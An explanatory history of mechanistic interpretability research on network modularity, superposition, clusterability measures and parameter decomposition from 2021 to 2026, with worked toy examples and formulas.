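# From modularity research to sparse dictionary learning and parameter decomposition

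## How a neural network can have parts

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. What it does depends on its internal numbers, from a handful in a toy network to billions in a language model, which a training procedure sets automatically. No engineer decides which numbers should deal with grammar and which with arithmetic, so it is an open question whether a trained network has parts at all, as an engine or a cell does. Several AI alignment researchers studied this question in 2021 and 2022. They called a network *modular* to the extent that it divides into *modules*, groups of elements that interact more with each other than with the rest.

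If a network divides into parts, people can study one part at a time, and perhaps change one without changing the others. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, is based on the hope that networks divide this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as breaking the network into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. Most of the work in this history concerns the first step, which has turned out to be hard.

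### Weights, activations and training

The network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are *weights*, which determine how strongly one quantity in the network feeds into another. The weights between two layers form a matrix. The other parameters are mostly biases, which are constants the network adds as it computes. The network multiplies an input by the first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, multiplies that by the next matrix, and so on until it produces the output. The intermediate results are the *activations*. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

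The most important nonlinear function here is ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between layers, the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, so extra layers would add nothing.

ReLU also gives one reason to expect a network to have parts. If z is negative on some input, the unit outputs zero, so the weights that read its output have no effect on that input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) mention this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and add that parameters can also go unused when a matrix responds only to directions in which the current activations do not point. They assume that a typical network does not use all of its parameters on every input, or at least not equally, because otherwise there would be no separable parts to find.

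Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Write θ for all the parameters together and L(θ) for the loss. *Gradient descent* then repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. Nothing in this rule mentions parts. If parts appear, it is because they help to lower the loss or because of some side effect of the search.

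### Activation space and parameter space

A *neuron* is one unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector in an m-dimensional *activation space*. Each neuron is one axis of that space, but the space has infinitely many other directions, and a property of the input may well correspond to a direction that combines many neurons. A property that the network represents, typically as a direction, is usually called a *feature*.

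Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a function like ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, makes the axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. Without such a function, one can rotate the activation space and undo the rotation in the next matrix, and the network's outputs stay the same even though its axes are completely different. The paper typically reserves the word "neuron" for layers where the axes are special.

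*Parameter space* has one dimension for each weight in the network, so a single vector in it specifies all the weights. This parameter vector describes the network itself, while an activation vector describes the network's internal state on one input. Gradient descent moves through parameter space, and in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) thought it natural to look for a network's parts there too, as smaller vectors that add up to the whole. They called these vectors parameter components. The difficulty is that a single vector has no obvious division into parts.

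The simplest pieces to divide a weight matrix into are *rank-one* matrices. A rank-one matrix is the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, so its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Multiplying it by an activation vector a gives u(v·a), which is u scaled by how far a points along v. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, so we need some further reason to prefer one set of pieces to another.

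*Ablation* often supplies that reason. To ablate a part is to remove or shrink it, for example by setting a neuron's activation to zero or multiplying a rank-one piece by one half. If the output does not change, the network was not relying on that part for that input.

With these ideas in hand, "does the network have parts?" breaks up into three questions:

- What counts as a part? Answers include a group of neurons, a direction in activation space and a vector in parameter space. The early measures of modularity were attempts at this question too.
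- How does one find the parts of a particular network? A definition may be perfectly good and still require a search through more combinations than any computer could try.
- Why would training produce parts? This asks about causes, such as the training data, the task or the cost of connections.

Progress on one of these may not advance the others. A procedure that always returns a list of pieces doesn't show that the network was already modular, and neither the list nor a good definition explains how the pieces formed.

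### Three features in two dimensions

A very small network shows why neurons, the obvious candidates for a network's parts, can be the wrong ones. It follows the design of Elhage and colleagues, who trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. This one has three features and two hidden dimensions, and its weights come from geometry instead of training.

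The input x is a list of three numbers, one for each feature, with zero meaning that the feature is absent. A matrix W with two rows and three columns maps x to two hidden activations, h = Wx. The columns of W are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

These are three arrows of length 1 pointing from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The network reads the features back by multiplying by the transpose of the same matrix and applying ReLU, so the output is ReLU(WᵀWx).

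Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two columns, which is 1 for a column with itself and −1/2 for any two different columns. If only feature 2 is present, with x = (0, 1, 0), the sum before ReLU is (−1/2, 1, −1/2). ReLU replaces the negative numbers with 0 and leaves (0, 1, 0), which is the input. By symmetry, the same holds for the other two features, and it holds for any positive value in place of 1. The two entries of −1/2 are *interference*, the effect of one feature on the values computed for the others. Elhage and colleagues note that negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because ReLU removes it.

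Now delete the second hidden neuron. (This is "neuron" in the loose sense, because no ReLU acts on the hidden layer.) Feature 2 produces the hidden activations (−1/2, √3/2), and the deletion leaves (−1/2, 0). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (−1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and ReLU turns this into (0, 0.25, 0.25). The output is now a faint report of features 2 and 3 in equal amounts, although feature 3 was never there. Here are all the cases:

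| Input | Intact network | First hidden neuron deleted | Second hidden neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

Deleting the first neuron destroys feature 1 and weakens features 2 and 3, and deleting the second makes features 2 and 3 impossible to tell apart. So the neurons are not the parts of this network, if a part must matter for some inputs and be removable on the others.

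The columns of W work much better as parts. Let Z₁ be the matrix with w₁ as its first column and zeros elsewhere, and define Z₂ and Z₃ in the same way. These three rank-one matrices add up to W. Suppose that only feature 2 is present, and multiply Z₁ by a and Z₃ by b, where a and b are between 0 and 1. The output is (−a/2, 1, −b/2) before ReLU, so it is (0, 1, 0) after ReLU whatever a and b are. Removing Z₁ and Z₃, or shrinking either by any amount, therefore doesn't change the output, but removing Z₂ changes it to (0, 0, 0).

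Braun and colleagues consider the same column matrices the reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms in the trained version of this model, though the match there is close but not exact. They also point out that standard matrix factorizations could not find these matrices even in principle. Singular value decomposition, for instance, yields at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is two here, but the model has three features.

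### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as when a two-dimensional layer represents three features. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features. Both hidden neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for features 2 and 3, and the second takes opposite values for features 2 and 3. Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, since features can't each have their own neuron when they outnumber the neurons.

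Superposition causes errors when features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both present, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). With all three present, the arrows cancel and the output is zero. Whether the triangle is a good arrangement therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present independently with probability p, and has the value 1 when present, the triangle's average squared error, summed over the three outputs, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving features 1 and 2 a dimension each and dropping feature 3 results in an average error of p. A compromise, which gives one feature its own dimension and puts the other two at opposite ends of the remaining dimension, has an average error of 2p². Of these three arrangements, the triangle has the lowest average error when p is below 1/3, the compromise when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and dropping a feature when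 p is above 1/2.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of behavior in networks they trained. With 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, a network trained on dense data (most features present most of the time) represented only the five most important features. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones at angles to each other. In a smaller test with two features and one dimension, the network switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. The parts that training produces can therefore depend on the statistics of the data, even when the architecture and loss stay the same.

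The toy model and its clear demonstration of superposition come from that 2022 paper. The idea is older, as the paper acknowledges, and closely related ideas exist in compressed sensing and neuroscience. In interpretability, *Zoom In* (2020) had already described the phenomenon. That article, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, is about circuits in an image model.

Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to large networks, but the case that their neurons are too mixed to interpret individually looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2022. The dispute concerns neurons in a language model's MLP layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that these neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, the small auxiliary networks that many researchers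 had adopted as an alternative to neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the famous early examples of superposition, including the one in *Zoom In*, were misreadings. Cammarata estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, but acknowledged that this figure depends on the threshold for "one job".

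Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still make the same easily described contribution in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron promotes the name John both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

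A network may need only a fraction of its neurons at a time, but that can still be a large number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of one language model (those in blocks that the model uses selectively), and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If every one of those neurons had a single clear job, larger parts would be easier to find, but researchers would still have to find out which neurons work together.

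### The course of events, 2021 to 2026

The modularity projects of 2021 and 2022 were about how to measure modules and what causes them, and related work up to 2024 looked for modules in the shape of the loss around a trained solution. From 2022, sparse autoencoders shifted much of the field's attention to features in activation space. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed splitting the parameters themselves and tested this on toy models. In June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more stable method that takes less compute and uses rank-one pieces. In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Some of the same people were involved from the modularity projects onward, but that alone doesn't show that the later methods grew out of the earlier questions.

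## The modularity projects of 2021 and 2022 and their questions

At AI Safety Camp, small teams of newcomers to alignment research each work on one problem for a few months, mostly online. Two of the six teams at the 2021 camp faced the question of what a network's parts are. One was trying to group neurons, and the other was trying to interpret a game-playing agent, whose neurons it found hard to understand. In 2022 a third team studied modularity itself.

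### Grouping neurons, or giving them up

Logan Smith, Viktor Rehnberg, Vlado Baca, Philip Blagoveschensky and Viktor Petukhov wanted to make networks easier to interpret by sorting their neurons into clusters with different functions. For this they needed a measure of how closely any two neurons are related, and they tried three:

- Jacobian correlation. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Two neurons are close if their derivatives vary together.
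- Coactivation. Two neurons are close if they tend to be active on the same inputs.
- Estimated mutual information. Two neurons are close if the activation of one reveals a lot about the activation of the other.

All three depend on what the network does with actual inputs as well as on its weights. The team could feed any of them to spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that turns a table of pairwise similarities into groups. To check whether the groups were meaningful, they looked at masking parts of the network for particular tasks. They also looked at images generated to activate a whole group, to see whether a group is easier to interpret than an equal number of neurons. They ran out of time before combining these steps. They warned that making a network modular is not the same as making it interpretable.

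Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick instead wanted to apply *feature visualization*, which searches for an input that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible, to an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. The search follows derivatives back from the neuron to the input. This works for an image classifier, but an agent's actions change what it sees next, and one usually can't take derivatives through a game. So the team trained another network to imitate the game, which let them search for sequences of play that maximized a neuron's activation at a chosen moment.

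The early results were promising, but the neurons showed *mixed selectivity*, a term from neuroscience for cells that respond to different features in different contexts. The team therefore began to optimize for directions in the agent's activation space, which they expected to give more meaningful categories than single neurons. Sharkey and Braun both later worked on parameter decomposition, and here they gave an early reason for not treating the neuron as the basic unit. Smith's team had kept neurons as the basic unit and looked for a better way to group them.

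### A question about evolution

The 2022 team consisted of Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq. Their mentor, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, had asked why evolution produces modular organisms when comparable computer simulations mostly don't. Animals, for example, have a separate heart and liver instead of one organ that does both jobs, whereas neural networks evolved by *genetic algorithms* tend to have connections between all their parts. These algorithms repeatedly mutate a population of candidates and keep the best.

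In *Selection Theorems*, Callum McDougall (2022) collected the team's five posts and described the subject as how to measure modularity and which factors select for it. A *selection theorem*, in Wentworth's sense, would specify when an optimization process favors a certain kind of structure. The team hoped for a single theorem that covers evolution, genetic algorithms and gradient descent. The project continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

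In a discussion at the time, Bushnaq rejected the idea that specialization needs no explanation because specialized parts work better. Many early networks mixed everything together and achieved a better loss than designs with a part for each subtask. If specialization doesn't always help, a theory has to explain when it does.

The team began with the leading theory in biology, *modularly varying goals*, in which goals change over time but keep the same subtasks. An animal's descendants may face a new temperature without facing new terrain, so it helps if evolution can adjust temperature control without disturbing the legs. The papers that proposed this theory hadn't defined a modular change, so the team wrote a definition.

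Suppose training alternates between two losses, L₁ and L₂. The change is modular if some network N₁ does well on L₁, some network N₂ does well on L₂, and their parameters differ only within a single module. For simplicity, the team took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible loss, in networks with far more parameters than the task needs. For example, if the goal switches from adding two handwritten digits to subtracting them, the parts that read the digits could stay the same while only the part that does the arithmetic changes.

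A commenter pointed out that this definition is too broad. If a task needs only 10% of the parameters, that 10% can change completely while the idle 90% stays the same, so switching between any two tasks would count as a modular change. Bushnaq agreed and thought the more promising fix was to discard the idle parameters first. The definition is also circular, since it assumes that we already know what a module is.

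Even with a sound definition of modularity, training won't necessarily find a modular solution just because one exists. The team argued that it might because modular networks could adapt faster when the goal changes. An entangled network may have to adjust nearly all of its parameters. If a modular network has to adjust only one module containing a tenth of the parameters, the optimizer has a tenth as many dimensions to search. The team admitted to noticing late that some entangled network might happen to need even fewer changes, which would weaken the argument.

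### The retina experiments

The main evidence for modularly varying goals came from a 2005 paper by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon. One of their experiments used a toy retina, a grid four pixels wide and two high, in which some patterns counted as "left" objects and others as "right" objects. They evolved tiny networks with a genetic algorithm, either on the fixed goal "left AND right" or on a goal that switched between that goal and "left OR right" every few training cycles.

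They reported that the fixed goal led to non-modular networks and the switching goal to very modular ones. In the modular networks, each side of the retina had its own module, and a small final part combined the two modules' answers. Only this final part had to change when the goal switched.

McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq tried to reproduce this and failed. Their networks came out non-modular under both the fixed and the switching goal, and varying the mutation rate, population size and selection strategy didn't change that. It wasn't an exact replication, because they used a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduce. They also skipped the paper's other experiment, which used logic circuits. I count this as moderate evidence against the original claim. As the team argued, a general effect shouldn't depend on such details, but they had not yet run the original code, which Kashtan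 still had and was willing to share.

*The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, a later paper by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013), suggested what might have gone wrong. It used almost the same retina task but kept the goal fixed and added a *connection cost*, a penalty on connections. The networks became modular in much the same way as Kashtan and Alon's, but only with the penalty. When the goal then switched once from AND to OR, the modular networks adapted faster. Clune and colleagues concluded that connection costs produce modularity, which then helps networks adapt to changing goals.

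This gave the 2022 team a new explanation for their failed replication. Training that repeatedly switches between the same two goals may select for networks fine-tuned to that particular switch. An entangled network could be excellent at switching between AND and OR but useless at any other change. Modular networks would have the advantage only when the next goal is new. The team also considered the possibility that their genetic algorithm couldn't find the modular solutions.

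To tell these apart, they proposed *randomly sampled modularly varying goals*. Training would draw from a large set of goals with the same subtasks and never, or only rarely, repeat one, so fine-tuning to a particular switch would be impossible. In one version, a network would see two handwritten digits M₁ and M₂ and have to output a·M₁ + b·M₂, where a and b change every so often during training. The network wouldn't receive a and b as inputs and could learn about them only through the loss. A good solution would presumably keep reading the digits in the same way and adjust only how it combines them. (What became of this and the other proposed experiments is a matter for the later discussion of causes.)

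The team didn't think connection costs were the whole answer either. Bushnaq thought their effect was practically confirmed, since a network with a limited number of connections must keep the most necessary ones, and some aspects of the world are more closely linked than others. But he also believed that some programs are modular, and physical distance can't explain that, because connecting distant units in software is no harder than connecting nearby ones.

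### The Q-score

To call one network more modular than another, the team needed a number. They started with the Q-score, the usual choice in the biological literature. It treats a network as a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges, and measures how far the edges fall inside groups more often than chance would give. For an undirected graph with m edges,

Q = (1/2m) Σᵥ,𝓌 [Aᵥ𝓌 − kᵥk𝓌/2m] δ(cᵥ, c𝓌).

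Here Aᵥ𝓌 is 1 if an edge joins nodes v and w and 0 otherwise, and kᵥ is the degree of v, the number of edges that touch it. The last factor is 1 if v and w are in the same group and 0 if they aren't. The term kᵥk𝓌/2m is roughly the number of edges one would expect between v and w after cutting every edge in half and joining the halves at random. If we add up the terms for each group, the formula becomes

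Q = Σ over groups of [(edges inside the group)/m − (total degree of the group/2m)²].

Take two triangles joined by a single edge. There are seven edges, so m = 7 and 2m = 14. If each triangle is a group, each has three edges inside it. Its degrees are 2, 2 and 3, the last because of the joining edge, which makes 7 in total. So

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 ≈ 0.36.

Putting all six nodes into one group gives Q = 0. A bad division, with two nodes from one triangle and one from the other in each group, can give −0.21. Scoring a whole graph means searching for the division with the highest Q. Even a random graph has some division that scores well, so the team normalized the score as Kashtan and Alon had, using the average score of graphs with randomly assigned edges as a baseline.

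The first problem is converting a neural network into a graph. The network's connections have positive and negative weights of every size, and the team found no conversion that was clearly right. Two strong connections can cancel each other on every input, and a neuron that never activates can have large weights that have no effect. Q still counts these weights, as does any score based on weights alone.

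### Clusters in trained image networks

The most thorough measurements on trained networks came from researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley and their collaborators. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) reported a first version in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. CHAI (2021) announced its replacement that April, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021). The new title no longer calls the networks modular, and the paper says only that its results give hope that networks are modular in some sense.

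They used the *normalized cut*, or n-cut, instead of Q. Each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in neighboring layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of their connection. For groups X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total edge weight leaving group i and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees in the group, with each degree now a sum of edge weights. A low n-cut means well-separated groups. In the graph of two triangles, one edge leaves each triangle and each has volume 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Dividing by the number of groups gives the share of a group's edge weight that leaves it, averaged over groups, which here is 1/7.

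Finding the best division is NP-hard, so in practice no known algorithm is fast enough for large graphs. Filan and colleagues instead used spectral clustering to find a good division into 12 groups. They then shuffled the weights within each layer, at least 50 times per network, and clustered the shuffled networks too. A trained network that scores lower than all its shuffles has some structure that doesn't come from the distribution of its weights alone.

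The table shows some of their results. An MLP is a plain fully connected network, and CNNs, including VGG and ResNet-50, are convolutional networks for images. MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are labeled image datasets, listed from easiest to hardest. Pruning here removed 90% of the weights. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and L1 regularization penalizes the total size of the weights.

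| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

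The differences are often statistically significant but small. In the first row, about 74% of a cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster on average, compared with 77% in the shuffled networks, so the clusters are hardly separate. The result depends on the type of network and the training method. When the researchers divided the networks into two clusters instead of 12, none of the MLPs they tested was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

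Some of their experiments tested what causes clustering. In one, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could help to have different neurons process each half, and these networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffles, than networks whose images contained two examples of the same digit. In another, they trained networks on random images with random labels. Networks that couldn't learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffles, but networks that memorized a smaller random dataset were. So clustering seems to come with learning something, and not from gradient descent alone. In a third, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were no more clusterable than those trained on the lines alone. This didn't fit the simple theory, which might lead one to expect a module for each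 kind of image.

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) described two tests of whether the clusters do anything, from follow-up work with the same collaborators. They measured a cluster's importance by how much performance suffered when they removed it, and its coherence by whether its neurons responded consistently to features of the input. Clustering found important and coherent groups, but not all the groups it found were important or coherent.

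The 2022 team warned in a footnote that, according to Filan, the researchers had rerun the experiments with another measure of modularity and found nothing beyond chance. The team did not specify the measure, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on this result. But they saw similar disagreements in their own work, where a score based on the size of the weights could show significant modularity in a network while a score based on derivatives showed none. More recently, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) reported that neither clusters based on weights nor clusters based on gradients helped with modularity.

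### Changing the score without changing the network

One flaw in scores based on weights is that they can change even when the network's function doesn't. If c is a positive number, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). So if one multiplies all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by c, and divides its outgoing weights by c, the network still computes the same function.

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. Input 1 feeds hidden neuron 1, which feeds output 1. Input 2 feeds hidden neuron 2, which feeds output 2. These two chains are the groups. One connection crosses between them, from hidden neuron 1 to output 2. All five weights are 1, and there are no biases. Four fifths of the edge weight is inside the groups, and each group has half the total degree, so Q = 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3. The n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4.

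Now multiply the incoming weights of both hidden neurons by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Each input-to-hidden weight | 1 | 10 |
| Each hidden-to-output weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.495 |
| n-cut | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Outputs | | same as original |

Output 2 depends on hidden neuron 1 exactly as much as before, but the cross-connection now looks negligible, and Q is almost 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

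Filan and colleagues dealt with this problem when they tried to train networks to be more clusterable, because penalizing a high n-cut would encourage the optimizer to rescale neurons in this way. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length √2. The penalty still lowered the n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, although test accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%. They describe the rescaling only as part of this training method, so their scores for ordinary MLPs still depend on how each neuron happens to be scaled.

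The graph also leaves out biases, even though a bias can determine whether a ReLU neuron is ever active. The 2022 team saw this omission as a serious sign that the measure might not capture the network's actual behavior.

### Measuring what one neuron sends to another

The team concluded that a proper measure should be about the information that parts of a network pass to each other, and not about the weights. The obvious tool is *mutual information*, the number of bits that two quantities have in common:

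I(B:C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂[P(b, c)/(P(b)P(c))].

The sum runs over the possible activations b and c of two neurons, and the probabilities are frequencies over the training data. An advantage of this measure is that it counts only the information in a signal that a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds only to whether a signal is above zero, it receives 1 bit when the signal is above zero for half of the inputs and 0.47 bits when it is above zero for nine inputs in ten, no matter how many decimal places the signal has.

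But two sets of neurons can have high mutual information even if no information passes between them. For example, a network might count the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two completely separate sets of neurons. Ducks cast shadows, so the counts are correlated and the two sets have high mutual information.

Subtracting the information that B and C both share with the input A removes too much. The input determines every activation in the network, so all the information that B and C share is also shared with A, and the difference is always zero. C could in principle work out from A anything that B computes, but in practice it may get the result from B, and the team wanted to measure that communication.

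Their solution was to intervene. They would run the network on the training data and record how often B takes each value. Then they would run it again while setting B to values drawn from that same distribution, but unrelated to the current input, and see how C responds. The proposed measure is

I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂[P(c | do(B = b))/P(c)],

where do(B = b), a notation from the study of causation, means that someone sets B to b instead of merely observing that value. (The team wrote I(B:C) for this too, and the arrow here only keeps the two formulas apart.)

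A coin toss shows the difference. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compare two ways of wiring the network:

| Wiring | Ordinary mutual information of B and C | After subtracting what both share with A | Interventional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C each copy A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B copies A, C copies B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only the interventional measure distinguishes the two cases, because setting B has no effect on C in the first and completely determines C in the second.

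The team had no proof that this was the right formula and had checked it only in a thought experiment with coin tosses. It fails in a slightly harder case. Let B copy A, and let C be 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree. In the ordinary run C is always 0, but under intervention C is 1 in half of the cases, so the formula divides by a probability of zero. Taking P(c) from the intervened runs avoids this, but the measure is then 0 bits even though C depends on B, because C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value B has. A working version would have to consider A and B together.

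To get from pairs of neurons to modules, the team suggested measuring the information exchanged across every way of dividing the network in two. The division with the least exchange would give the modules, and the score would be the ratio of the average exchange over all divisions to this minimum. Even 20 neurons can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, so the team planned to estimate the average from a sample of divisions and search for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, using measures that took less computation for most of the steps.

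When they published the proposal in July 2022, they added that individual neurons might not be the best way to describe a network's computation, because some neurons are polysemantic. After input from the researcher Quintin Pope, they were considering defining modules as subspaces of "feature space" instead of as groups of neurons. A subspace can be spanned by directions that each combine many neurons. Sharkey and Braun's team had turned from neurons to directions a year earlier, for a similar reason, but the 2022 team credited Pope and didn't mention that earlier work. They said their thinking on this was in its infancy.

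### The questions they posed

These are the main questions that the projects raised, most of them from the 2022 team:

- What is modularity, in terms general enough for any network? A definition designed for convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.
- What are modules made of: neurons, directions or subspaces?
- Which division of a network is the right one, and into how many modules? The team favored the division that scores as most modular, but had no settled way to choose the number.
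- How much do modules communicate, as opposed to merely having information in common?
- Do modules contain smaller modules, as organs contain cells? The team wanted a measure that would apply at every level.
- What causes modularity? Besides varying goals and connection costs, they suggested that noisy inputs might force a network to throw information away, or that a network with enough parameters can't coordinate them all and has to break up. They also wanted to know how modular a network is before any training.
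- Do modular solutions lie in broader minima, where one can change the parameters more before the loss rises? Early experiments on the retina task suggested that they do, and the team soon took up the more general question of what makes a minimum broad.
- Would an agent keep its goal in a module of its own? One could train an agent on many objectives that all require the same navigation skills, and look for a part that changes with the objective. In the most hopeful version, researchers would find an agent's goal while it was still weak and freeze those parameters as it became more capable. The team highly doubted that this would work, and offered it as a story about why the foundations mattered.

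## Looking for modules in the loss landscape, 2022 to 2024

The 2022 team soon returned to the question of what makes a minimum broad. Gradient descent probably ends up in broad basins (the low-loss regions around broad minima) more easily than in narrow ones, and some researchers suspected that networks in broad basins also generalize better to new data. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq (2022) gave an answer that also suggested new units for building modules.

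Three months earlier, Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022) had studied the perfectly flat directions, along which the network's outputs on the training data don't change, and linked them to networks that discard information about their inputs. In a comment, Bushnaq objected that the steepness of the other directions matters too, and guessed that a modular network would have less extreme curvatures.

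### Curvature and features

Suppose that a network with a single output f(x, θ) fits its training data perfectly, and that the loss is L(θ) = ½ Σₓ (f(x, θ) − y(x))², where y(x) is the correct output for input x. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so second derivatives determine how fast the loss rises nearby. The table of all second derivatives is the *Hessian*. Differentiating twice gives

∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = Σₓ [(∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ) + (f − y) ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ].

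The second term vanishes because f = y on every training input. If we write gⱼ(x) for ∂f/∂θⱼ, the Hessian is simply

Hⱼₖ = Σₓ gⱼ(x) gₖ(x).

This is an *inner product* of functions. It is the dot product of the list of values gⱼ takes on the training inputs and the corresponding list for gₖ. The functions are *orthogonal* if their inner product is zero.

McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq illustrated this with f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x. The derivatives with respect to the three parameters are 1, x and cos x, which are also the three features that this network adds up. Its Hessian therefore contains the inner products of its features:

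| | 1 | x | cos x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Σ 1 | Σ x | Σ cos x |
| x | Σ x | Σ x² | Σ x cos x |
| cos x | Σ cos x | Σ x cos x | Σ cos² x |

When the training inputs are −π, 0 and π, the eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 2, 4 and about 19.7, so the loss rises in every direction from the minimum. When the inputs are −2π, 0 and 2π, cos x equals 1 at all three, which makes it indistinguishable from the constant feature, and the curvatures are 0, 6 and about 79. The curvature is zero in the direction that raises θ₀ and lowers θ₂ by the same amount, because this change leaves all three outputs the same.

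Along a direction with curvature h, the parameters can move √(2ε/h) before the loss rises by ε. A basin is therefore broad when the network has few independent features or when its features are small.

The team hoped that orthogonal features would lead to a better measure of modularity, one that ignores connections that cancel each other. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation, and that a neuron in the next layer receives their activations with weights 5 and −5. A graph of the weights has two strong connections, although no signal gets through. If we instead describe the first layer by two orthogonal directions, the sum of the two neurons and their difference, both connections disappear, because the weight from the sum is 5 − 5 = 0 and the difference is always zero.

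To do this for a whole layer, one multiplies the activation vector by its transpose, sums the resulting matrices over the training data, and uses the eigenvectors of the sum as new axes. McDougall and colleagues suspected that a modularity measure should be based on the strengths of the connections between these axes. They planned to check whether polysemantic neurons would mostly disappear in the new description.

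The commenter carboniferous_umbraculum asked how the post defined "feature", since it seemed to use the word for any derivative of the output with respect to a parameter. The problem was hard to see in the post's example because the output there is linear in the parameters. Bushnaq replied that a feature is a function from the input to the activation of a neuron or a combination of neurons.

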